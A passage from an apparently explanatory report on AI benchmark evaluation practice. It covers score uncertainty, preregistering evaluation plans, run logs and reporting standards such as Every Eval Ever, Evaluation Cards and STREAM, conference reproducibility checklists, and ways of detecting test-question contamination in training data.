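These formulas apply only if the questions are drawn independently. If the 500 questions came from 100 passages with five questions each, a model might get all five questions on a passage wrong for the same reason. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of questions per passage and *r* is the correlation between results from the same passage. With *m* = 5 and a correlation of 0.2 between the paired differences, the variance rises by a factor of 1.8, and the z value of 1.8 falls to about 1.4. If the correlation were 1, the benchmark would in effect have only 100 questions.

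Asking each question several times reduces a different source of chance, the variation in a model's answers from run to run. Suppose the new model always gets 400 of the questions right and has a 30% chance on each of the other 100. Its average score is 86%, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between runs. Averaging ten runs removes most of this variation, but reduces the standard error only from 1.6 to 1.3 points. Even a million runs would leave it at about 1.25, because they would all use the same 500 questions. Repeated runs are therefore a poor substitute for more questions, but they do make it harder for a developer to benefit from a lucky run, provided the number of runs is fixed in advance and the average is reported.

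AI 800-3, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends a more ambitious method, generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate how hard each question is and separate the sources of variation in the scores. NIST tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Using these statistical models requires further assumptions and choices, which is another reason to specify the analysis in the plan.

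### Registering the plan

Outsiders can't rely on a plan kept in a company's private files, because the company can rewrite it. Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, measures and analysis with a timestamp, somewhere the researchers can't alter them, before anyone sees the results. Most jurisdictions require it for clinical trials, where drug companies had often hidden evidence that a drug did not work. Psychologists adopted it after finding that many published results did not replicate. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, cite Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, which had to retract 18 papers after investigators found that its researchers had often reanalysed data until they got a significant result.

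Carro and colleagues propose a version of preregistration for AI evaluations. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, then register the plan before running any tests. They may change it later, but they must record and justify each change. The published results include a list of departures from the plan, which readers can judge for themselves.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a preregistered audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, discloses that its researchers did not complete a planned confirmatory subsample. Without the registration, readers would have had no reason to suspect that the subsample was missing.

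#### When the model already exists

Preregistration works in medicine because the patients have not yet taken the drug when the plan is registered. But anyone with access to a language model can run the whole experiment in an afternoon, adjust the prompt until they get the result they want, and register the plan the next morning as if they had not yet run it.

Thomas and colleagues suggest that researchers who use language models as instruments, for example to sort documents, register a plan for a model that nobody has released yet. The researchers refine their method on current models, register it, and run the final analysis on the first suitable model to come out afterwards. The registration has to include the exact prompts and settings, what counts as a valid answer, what to do with invalid ones, and a rule for choosing the model, stated precisely enough for a stranger to apply.

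They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled peer reviews from 2020 as written by humans or by AI. The AI share should have been zero, because chatbots were not yet widely available. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and they should have picked the later day half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a "hack" whenever a combination moved the result at least three points in the desired direction. When a combination did this on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries.

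Thomas and colleagues then followed their own advice by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026 and waiting for the next eligible model, Grok 4.20. Of seven combinations that had produced a false result on the previous model, six failed on the new one. Three points is a low threshold, though. In the diary task, a false result would have needed a shift of nine points to be statistically significant, so some of the blocked hacks might never have fooled anyone. About a quarter of the hacks survived, so waiting for the next model is a useful but incomplete safeguard.

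A developer evaluating its own model has an even greater advantage, because it can run a public benchmark on hundreds of checkpoints before anyone outside knows that the model exists. Its registration is convincing only if some part of the test is not yet available to the developer. It could register the plan during training and commit to testing the final checkpoint, whatever its score, or it could agree to be tested on questions that someone else has kept secret from it.

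If the plan is sensitive, the developer can publish a hash of it and reveal the text later. The developer could still register a dozen plans and reveal only the one that worked, so the registry would have to show how many plans the developer had filed.

#### How often evaluators do it

Preregistration seems to be very rare in AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way to report evaluations, which includes a field for preregistration. According to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding appeal for a tool that would register evaluation plans, this field was filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. That means none of them, since even one would have rounded to 0.2%. But the figure comes from someone with an interest in showing that the tool is needed, and an empty field may sometimes mean that a registration took place but was not recorded.

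#### The objection from engineering

Many engineers would say that preregistration doesn't suit their work, because they build models by trying things and keeping what helps, and would get very little done if they had to announce every experiment in advance. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* accepts part of this objection. People who build predictive models often don't care which type of model they end up with, as long as it predicts well, so committing to one at the outset can be needlessly restrictive. The paper therefore describes a protocol with two parts. Before training, researchers answer only the questions they can settle without looking at how the data are related.

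The objection applies to development but not to the published score. A developer can try 200 prompts on practice questions without telling anyone, then register one prompt and one scoring rule for the test whose score it will publish. It gives up very little except the freedom to change the prompt or scoring rule after a bad result.

A better objection to preregistration is that plans contain mistakes. If the registered prompt confuses the rival's model, following the plan would produce a useless comparison. Evaluators can correct the plan and report the results under both versions side by side. Preregistration also can't fix a poor benchmark. A developer could register every detail of a test that measures the wrong thing, follow the plan exactly, and still mislead its customers.

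### Official guidance

Governments have begun to publish advice on planning evaluations. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft was open for comment until 31 March, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Ten governments and their AI institutes built on that draft in July 2026, when they completed *Best Practice*, the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. *Best Practice* is written for third-party evaluators who use existing automated tests, and does not cover how to build a new benchmark or interpret the results.

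The network wants evaluators to specify what they are evaluating, and why, before they develop or run a test, and to refer to this in their report. Several of its instructions on construct validity repeat the checklist by Bean and colleagues almost word for word, so official advice has adopted academic work on the subject within a year. Evaluators should also read some of the questions themselves, check that the benchmark has enough of them, and make sure it is not "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too highly to be told apart. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who develop AI safety benchmarks, found that the field has no established norms for when to revise or retire one, which makes this last check important. If a program marks the answers, evaluators should compare a sample of its marks with human judgements.

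Every model should be marked the same way, but identical prompts can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another and hide what it can do. The network's guidance therefore lets evaluators adjust prompts when they want to find a model's best performance. This gives them back some of the discretion that a fixed plan is meant to remove, so the guidance asks them to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A plan could go further by giving evaluators the same number of attempts to improve the prompt for each model, using practice questions that don't count towards the score.

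*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026) summarises the French institute's advice for evaluators with little time or money, which is to start with the decision that the test will inform and ask which results would change it. A hospital choosing between two models might find that a ten-point lead would affect its choice but a 2.6-point lead would not. It would need far fewer test questions to detect the larger lead.

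## Reporting results so that others can repeat them

A registered plan shows outsiders what a developer intended to do in a test. To repeat the test, or to judge whether its score is comparable with somebody else's, they also need a record of what the developer did, but most published scores come without one.

### What a run log has to contain

For the invented developer's score of 86.0%, the run log would need at least these entries:

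| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact name and date of the version, a hash of its weights, and the service or software that ran it |
| Questions | The release of the benchmark, and a list of the 500 questions |
| Prompt | The full text sent to the model, including instructions and worked examples |
| Sampling settings | A temperature of 0.6 (higher values make the model's choice of words more random) and a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer |
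| Tools | None. For an agent, the software around the model and the limits on its time and spending |
| Attempts | One answer per question; 12 earlier checkpoints tried on the same questions |
| Scoring code | The program that picked out and marked each final answer, with its version number |
| Raw outputs | All 500 answers in full, each with its mark |

A missing entry can hide a difference much larger than the developer's 2.6-point lead. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7% on the benchmark MMLU in one evaluation and 48.8% in another. The two evaluations used different harnesses, the programs that put questions to a model and mark its answers. One harness compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, while the other compared the probabilities it gave to the full answers. Both scores were reported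 honestly, but a reader comparing two models' scores from different harnesses could easily conclude that the weaker model was better.

Two programs can also use the same name for different calculations. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, is e^(*L*/*N*), where *L* is the model's total prediction error and *N* is the length of the text. Lower is better. Some programs measure the length in tokens and others in words. For the same text and total error, Llama 2 7B gets 5.47 with tokens and 8.79 with words, because the text has fewer words than tokens.

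Raw outputs are the bulkiest entry and probably the most useful, because others can use them to diagnose problems that they couldn't diagnose from average scores. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project at Stanford, on three models and compared their results with the official ones question by question. On one benchmark, about 92% of the scores matched, which is roughly what they would expect given the randomness in the models' answers. On a reasoning test, the official records for the Pythia models contained blank answers, which had scored zero. The same models did write answers in the rerun, and some were right, so the official zeros came from a fault in the original run. On a third benchmark, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same recipe, because the data software had put the rows in a different order.

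### A common format for results

Every Eval Ever is a standard file format for evaluation results and a public database of them. Each record has up to five parts: who produced the result and where it came from, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores, and (optionally) the answer to every question. The format also includes whether higher or lower scores are better, since 0.31 would be good on a test of toxic language and poor on a test of programming. The record marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in a default.

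Converters turn the logs of three popular harnesses into this format, so users of those harnesses have little extra work. Contributors can't alter a record once the database has accepted it, and must file a correction instead. If two evaluations disagree, as they did for LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both.

By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, collected from sources in 31 different formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all of these evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a good reason to save the details the first time. But the details are mostly missing. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 23% of records include the temperature, and 27% name the platform that ran the model. If every record counts equally, only about 2% name the platform, so the sources that supply most of the results must rarely report it.

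### How Evaluation Cards work

*Evaluation Cards*, a project from June 2026 by an overlapping group of researchers, uses this database to show readers what is missing. The researchers reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations. They then built a website that joins three kinds of data:

- descriptions of benchmarks, which a language model writes from the benchmarks' papers and web pages, and which software then checks for factual consistency;
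- run data from Every Eval Ever;
- facts about the models, such as release dates and sizes, from public catalogues.

Results from different sources are hard to combine because the sources use different names for the same model. One leaderboard may list "gpt-4" where another lists "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", and software has to match these names before anyone can compare the scores.

Each score then gets a path with up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite of several benchmarks, the benchmark itself, a split (one part of the benchmark), and the metric. For example, the path for the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH consists of the MATH family, the composite published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the benchmark MATH-500, its advanced mathematics questions, and accuracy. A reader can see from this path that the score covers only part of one version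 of MATH.

The website computes four signals:

- reproducibility: whether the record includes the temperature and the limit on answer length. For agents, it must also describe the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run;
- completeness: the average over 28 fields that describe the benchmark and its results, each worth between 0 and 1. A field with four parts, two of them filled in, counts as 0.5;
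- provenance: whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and whether anyone else has reported it too;
- comparability: whether the reported scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, either between settings or between organisations.

The last signal means a gap of more than five points on a scale from 0 to 100. If an outside laboratory tested the invented developer's model and got 82.0% instead of 86.0%, the website would not flag the result, even though it would put the model behind its rival's 83.4%. But on a test with only 30 questions, two extra right answers by luck would trigger the signal. A better rule would account for the number of questions.

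Readers can choose between two views of the same record. The view for researchers lists the names of the missing fields, while the summary for policymakers describes them in sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

### What is missing from published scores

The project applied these signals to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

| Finding | Result | Based on |
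|---|---|---|
| Results lacking at least one field needed for reproducibility | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Median completeness of documentation | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from one party only | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs |
| Groups of results that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups with scores from several organisations |
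| Reproducibility fields filled in by developers, and by third parties | 0.0% and 16.6% | 180 pairs that both had reported |

The first figure is the most striking because the standard is so low. A result passes if it comes with two numbers, even if the prompt, random seed and scoring code are unpublished, so many of the remaining 3.5% are probably unrepeatable too. For GPT-5, 202 of 213 results failed. But a field can be empty in the database even though the developer published the information elsewhere, such as in an appendix that nobody has copied into it. Some commercial models also don't let users set a temperature, so evaluators have no obvious value to report.

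The completeness figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A score of 10.7% equals three of the 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one of the automatically written descriptions. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the others 11%. The median benchmark has no description, so the low figure may reflect how far the project had got more than how well benchmark makers document their work.

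The 51.9% covers only the 181 groups in which different organisations' scores on the same metric could be compared. Several parties had reported results for only about 900 pairs of model and benchmark, and in most of those the scores presumably could not be compared. *Evaluation Cards* found a large disagreement in just 7.2% of the 900 pairs. The 181 groups are a tiny and unrepresentative sample, so the 51.9% does not show that half of all published scores are unreliable. Some of the gaps in these groups are large, though. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

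Some disagreements between reported scores may come from imprecise model names. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, while the research organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two may have tested different models. If so, the missing detail is which model was tested, the first item in the run log.

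The comparison between developers and third parties uses only 180 pairs. Third parties often use standard harnesses, which record the settings automatically, whereas many of the developers' figures probably come from announcements. The comparison therefore shows only that outsiders can see less of the developers' records, not that developers keep worse ones. This limited view matters most for agent benchmarks, 15.1% of which had results only from developers, compared with 0.8% of safety benchmarks.

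These figures don't measure the quality of the tests or show how many scores are wrong, since the project did not rerun any tests. The researchers warn that companies may present a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation. They chose not to give grades or pass marks, but acknowledge that this won't entirely prevent such claims.

### EvalCards and STREAM

EvalCards, a separate proposal with a similar name, are much shorter. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a summary that is meant to be quick for developers to write, clear to non-specialists, and shown wherever people download or use the model. Each card lists the types of input and output the developer tested, the languages, and the results for abilities and safety. For each result, it names the ability, benchmark, metric and style of prompt.

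Developers should report a score for each test without worked examples in the prompt, so that readers can compare models on equal terms. A card filled in for Ai2's OLMo 2 7B has such a score for only three of nine ability tests. The model's 85.1% on grade-school mathematics came from prompts with eight worked examples, so it would not be comparable with a rival's score obtained without them. The card also has no set place for the temperature, the number of runs or the scoring code, so it would help someone choose a model more than it would help them repeat the test.

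STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, at first only for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test relates to, how its makers built and scored it, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the results of human experts or another comparison, and the conclusions. If some details could help an attacker, the developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body instead.

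Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three company reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. They counted 23 criteria because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking. The best-documented test for OpenAI's o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best-documented test for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

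Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met any of the other seven. The reports all lacked example questions, a full account of how the testers had prompted the model, and a statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, which suggests no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later published its recommended version, in which the model has to pick every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Readers could have judged the first result better if the report had explained that the easier format might hide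 an improvement.

These scores are a limited basis for judging the companies. Reed and his colleagues helped to design STREAM, and they chose reports that were already among the most detailed. The companies had published those reports before the standard existed. The scoring was partly subjective, although two analysts usually scored each test separately and the companies could object before publication. The findings are more than a year old, and the companies may have changed their reports since.

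### Checklists at conferences

Academic conferences have been trying to improve reporting for longer. NeurIPS began requiring a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and the main NLP conferences, which the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) oversees, introduced one in 2020. Both have since extended their checklists to cover ethics.

The ACL's Responsible NLP checklist has 23 questions, each answered yes, no or not applicable. Five are general, such as whether the authors ran computational experiments, and the other 18 cover details. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) says that authors who answer yes to a detailed question must name the section of the paper that deals with it, and those who answer no must explain why. The questions on experiments cover the model's size, the computing budget, the settings, the software, and whether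 a score is an average, a maximum or a single run, but they do not cover the raw outputs.

The NeurIPS checklist had 15 questions in 2024, including whether the paper provides its data and code, reports error bars and gives enough information for others to reproduce its main results. Authors justify each answer in a sentence or two. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reprints the instructions, under which the organisers reject without review any paper that lacks a checklist. Reviewers see the answers and take them into account, and the final checklist appears with the paper.

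In *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), Magnusson, Smith and Dodge examined the older ACL checklist using 10,405 submissions from 2020 and 2021. Papers with more yes answers were more likely to be accepted, but those with only yes answers were accepted less often than this trend predicted. They suspect that some of these papers' authors ticked every box without reading the questions. Reviewers seem to have judged such papers on their contents.

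This study relied on what authors said about their own papers. Magnusson and his colleagues point to NeurIPS 2019, where authors said they provided code with 38.8% of submissions, but at least one reviewer reported code for only 27.7%. If the same proportion of claims failed at the ACL conferences, about 33% of submissions linked to code, rather than the claimed 45.9%. Dishonesty doesn't explain the whole gap, because some authors answer yes when they plan to release their code later, and a hurried reviewer can overlook a link.

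Jinnath and Zhao analysed the checklist answers for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, an NLP conference that published them. In 15.5% of main-track papers, the answers contradicted one another. For example, some authors said they had not used or created any datasets, code or models, but then said they had documented them. Of the explanations for "no" answers, 44.9% were blank or had at most ten words.

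A short explanation may be good, so the second figure probably exaggerates the problem. The contradictions are better evidence of carelessness. Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check the yes answers against the papers, but they came across some that were wrong. Several authors who claimed to discuss the risks of their work cited a section that covered only its technical limitations.

### Repeating published experiments

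The best test of a report is whether somebody can use it to repeat the experiment. Human evaluations, in which people rate or rank a system's output, are particularly hard to repeat because the result may depend on who the people were, what instructions they had and what they saw on the screen.

"Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws", a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Anya Belz and many colleagues, describes a search for human evaluations in NLP that several laboratories could repeat. Only 13% of the papers the group considered had evaluations that were practical to repeat and for which it could obtain enough information. The group then found that all but one of the experiments it had selected contained flaws serious enough to make repeating them of doubtful value.

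Researchers repeating a study can sometimes fill gaps in the published report by asking the people who ran it. In *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), a team that repeated a human evaluation of software for finding translation errors thanked the two original researchers for their help. But this only works while the original researchers can be reached and still have their files.

Whether a repeat succeeds also depends on what has to match. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) distinguishes between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. A repeat might give different numbers and still confirm that one system is better than another. This happened when Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated part of a study of automatically written explanations for fact-checks. Their participants ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims by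 how much of the important information they covered. The new numbers differed slightly from the originals but supported the same conclusions.

Automatic evaluations should be easier to repeat, since a computer does the scoring. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz et al., 2021) describes reruns that produced 120 comparisons with published scores. The new score was the same in 60 of these, better in 12 and worse in 22. The other 26 runs failed or took too long. Scores would fall more often than they rose if researchers tended to publish their luckier runs, but a split of 22 to 12 could easily be chance.

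Loakman and Lin's repeat is part of ReproNLP, a continuing programme to find out whether the field is becoming more reproducible. Jinnath and Zhao cite a survey of 149 researchers, conducted in 2022 and again in 2024, which found that attitudes to reproducibility were slowly improving but that substantial obstacles remained.

### Why reports change faster than experiments

Authors usually fill in a checklist when the experiments are over and the deadline is near. Adding a sentence about the sampling temperature takes a minute, while running an experiment five more times to get error bars may take weeks. Reviewers rarely have time to rerun anything. An author in a hurry can therefore satisfy the checklist most easily by changing the paper's text.

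Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Magnusson and colleagues compared the checklist answers for accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had examined by hand. Reporting had become more common for eight of ten items, such as the settings of the best model. Some of the increase may not be real, because authors tend to overstate what they report. The rates then hardly changed between conferences over the next year, as if the checklist had prompted people to write down what they already knew and then had no further effect.

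An experiment at NeurIPS 2024 also mostly changed the writing. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) gave authors a language model that compared their checklist answers with their papers. Authors submitted 234 papers to the tool, and over 70% of those who answered a survey afterwards found it useful. In the 40 cases where authors submitted a paper twice, they tended to write much longer justifications for their answers the second time. The researchers could also get better marks from the tool by having an AI model rewrite the justifications with invented details.

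Even inspecting the code may not be enough. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four leading security conferences. About 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and 44% of those worked, or about 18% of all the papers. The study found no statistically significant improvement from the committees that the conferences had set up to test the materials.

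There is some evidence that checklists help. At NeurIPS 2019, where the organisers encouraged authors to share code as well as requiring the checklist, 74.4% of the final papers linked to their code. Reviewers had found the code useful in 1,315 reviews. In the survey at NeurIPS 2024, 35 authors described specific changes they intended to make to their papers. Some checklist questions are also hard to answer truthfully without doing the work they ask about. An author who has run an experiment only once cannot honestly report how much its results vary. Other answers can be checked by anyone, such as whether a link leads to the code. Checklists seem to work best for items like these, which are easy to check.

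Keita and Homan want conferences to go further and require a signed record from monitoring software that the author doesn't control. Their tool, K-Veritas, records the code, the settings, the output and the computer's activity, and counts every run it observes, including the failures. But an author could still keep unsuccessful runs out of the record by doing them on a machine without the software.

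A simpler improvement would be to publish the logs that evaluation harnesses already produce. These logs record the settings the program used, so nobody has to remember them at the deadline. For a benchmark whose questions are public, a developer could, with little effort, attach all 500 of the model's answers to its announcement, and any reader could then grade them again.

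## Keeping test questions secret and leaderboards fair

When a benchmark's questions are public, anyone can rerun the test, but the questions can also end up in the next model's training data. That model's score will then partly reflect memorization. An outsider can't detect this from even a careful run log, and will get the same inflated score by repeating the test.

### How questions leak and what a leak does to a score

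Copies of popular benchmarks are easy to find on the web, and developers usually try to remove them from their training text. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of the questions may survive this cleaning. Text generated by another model that was exposed to the questions may survive it too. Testing can also leak the questions, because anyone who tests a model through a company's online service has to send them to the company and trust it not to train on them. A developer might also train on test questions deliberately to get a better score.

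Suppose that 50 of the 500 questions in the invented benchmark leaked, and that the new model gets all 50 right. If it gets 380 of the other 450 right, or 84.4%, its total is 430 out of 500, the announced 86.0%. The leak has added about 1.6 points. If the leak didn't raise the rival's 83.4%, the real lead is about one point, not 2.6.

The inflation equals the leaked share multiplied by the model's true error rate, here 10% × 15.6%, so weaker models gain more from the same leak. A model that could answer 40% of the questions unaided would gain six points.

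This calculation assumes that a leak helps only with the leaked questions, which may be too optimistic. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied "semantic duplicates", training items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They trained Olmo 3 on such duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. They then diluted the duplicates to 4 in every 10,000 training items, which they estimated to be the natural rate. Scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

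The effect varied between benchmarks. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so the experiment shows what such a leak could do, not what has happened to MuSR. Dropping the leaked questions and reporting the score on the rest is a common defence, but the result suggests that such a score, like the 85.3% in the invented model card, may still be inflated.

### Searching for copies

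Searching the training text for runs of words from each test question works well for finding exact copies, if developers search all of their data. Ai2 reports results on the ZebraLogic benchmark, but Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the benchmark's test set in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. Outsiders could find this mistake only because Ai2 publishes its data, and Ai2 has since fixed it.

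Text searches are much worse at catching paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues collected semantic duplicates of questions from two programming benchmarks, CodeForces and MBPP, and ran them through the filters that developers had described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, along with some standard alternatives. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that tolerates changes in wording, and lists 36 possible leaks that only this tool flagged.

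Spiesberger and colleagues report that 76% of CodeForces problems and 100% of MBPP problems have at least one semantic duplicate in the Olmo 3 data. These figures may be too high. An AI model judged about a hundred candidates per problem in each dataset and wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, a problem with no duplicates would almost certainly get a false match. A stronger model rechecked the matches, which should have removed many errors. A safer figure is 28.4%, the share of CodeForces problems whose single closest match was a duplicate.

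It is also debatable whether all of this is contamination. One MBPP question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a common exercise for programming students. A model trained on this exercise can still do something useful, but its success is poor evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems.

### Marker strings

The makers of a benchmark can put a unique random string, called a canary, in every file so that developers can remove any page containing it from their training data. If a model reproduces the string, it was almost certainly trained on a page containing it, because a random string can't be guessed. But training on a copy of the questions without the string leaves no such trace, and *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that canaries can't stop a developer who wants to train on the test. Many benchmarks don't have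 a canary. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), these include ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, which all feed into popular leaderboards.

BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced canary strings in 2022. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that have reproduced BIG-bench's string. These models may not have trained on BIG-bench's questions, since people also put the string in articles about evaluation. Google's Dave Orr has confirmed that the company doesn't use canary strings to filter its training data. Instead, it removes text that contains benchmark questions. This catches copies that have lost the string, but only for benchmarks that Google thinks to look for.

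A canary can also reveal that a private test has leaked. *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that attaches one to every private question and searches models' outputs for exact or nearly exact copies. The same string also appears in the benchmark's public files, so a model could have picked it up there. A string used only in the private questions would be better evidence of a leak.

### Testing a model's memory

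Outsiders who can't search the training data can test whether the model remembers the questions. A popular method is to give it the first part of a question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this method gives false alarms, using seven open-weight models and 60 recent competition problems. The models never completed a problem exactly after seeing 40% or 60% of it, but they did so 8.6% of the time after seeing 80%, often because the missing part was a stock phrase such as "Find m+n". When near matches also counted, the false alarm rate was 2.1% even at 60%.

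The test can also miss a leak. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, when given the first 60% of each problem. Anand tested a model that DeepSeek had built by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, and it completed only 2.6%. DeepSeek's model may have kept the benefit of the leak while losing the ability to reproduce the questions, although Anand's results don't prove this.

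Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, designed a test with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. It relies on the order of the questions in the published file. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, it works like this:

1. Split the file into 50 groups of 20 consecutive questions.
2. Calculate how likely the model considers the text of each group, with the questions in their published order.
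3. Shuffle the questions within each group about 50 times and calculate the average likelihood.
4. Subtract this average from the figure for the published order, working with logarithms.
5. Use a t-test to see whether the differences average more than zero across the 50 groups.

A model that wasn't trained on the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders, provided the questions were originally in random order. The tester can therefore set the false-alarm rate in advance, usually at 5%. Numbered questions or duplicates can break this guarantee.

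Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text in which they had planted ten test sets. They detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in a billion, but missed the three that appeared once. Detection became reliable at about four copies. Their method finds only word-for-word copies in the original order, and the tester needs the probabilities the model gives to a text, which many commercial services don't reveal.

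### Writing a parallel test

Another way to expose a leak is to write new questions that closely resemble the old ones. If a model does much worse on the new test, it probably learned something specific to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

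To build GSM1k, a team had people write 2,108 problems without help from AI, matching the number of steps in GSM8K's solutions. Other people solved each problem independently, and the team discarded those with conflicting answers. After further checks, it kept 1,205 problems whose answers were similar in size to GSM8K's. When people tried to pick out the new problem from a set of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of GSM1k's problems than of GSM8K's, so the new test was no harder.

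The models with the largest drops scored about 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen GSM8K.

A parallel test can detect large effects but not small ones. If the invented developer's model scored 86.0% on the old test and 84.4% on 500 fresh questions, the 1.6-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Writing more new questions would help only a little, because the old test's score alone has a standard error of 1.55 points. A model that trained on paraphrases might also do equally well on both tests, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that such training improves performance on unseen questions of the same kind.

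*Excess Separability* recommends creating the parallel test at the same time as the original benchmark. The benchmark's makers would set aside some of their questions at random and release them separately, or only to people who agree not to redistribute them. Random selection makes the two sets equally hard on average, so nobody has to write imitations of the original questions years later.

### How reliable detection is now

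Reinforcement learning has made leaks harder to detect. Older detectors look for text that the model predicts unusually well, but reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than training the model to imitate text. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted test questions in the reinforcement learning stage and found that existing detectors did little better than guessing.

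Their own method asks the model to solve a problem, then solve it a different way, and compares how uncertain the model was at each token of the two answers. Very similar patterns suggest that the model is repeating a solution it learned in training. The method improved on the older detectors by up to 30% on a standard measure of how well a method separates leaked questions from clean ones.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning can weaken the evidence of a leak from an earlier training stage while the score stays inflated.

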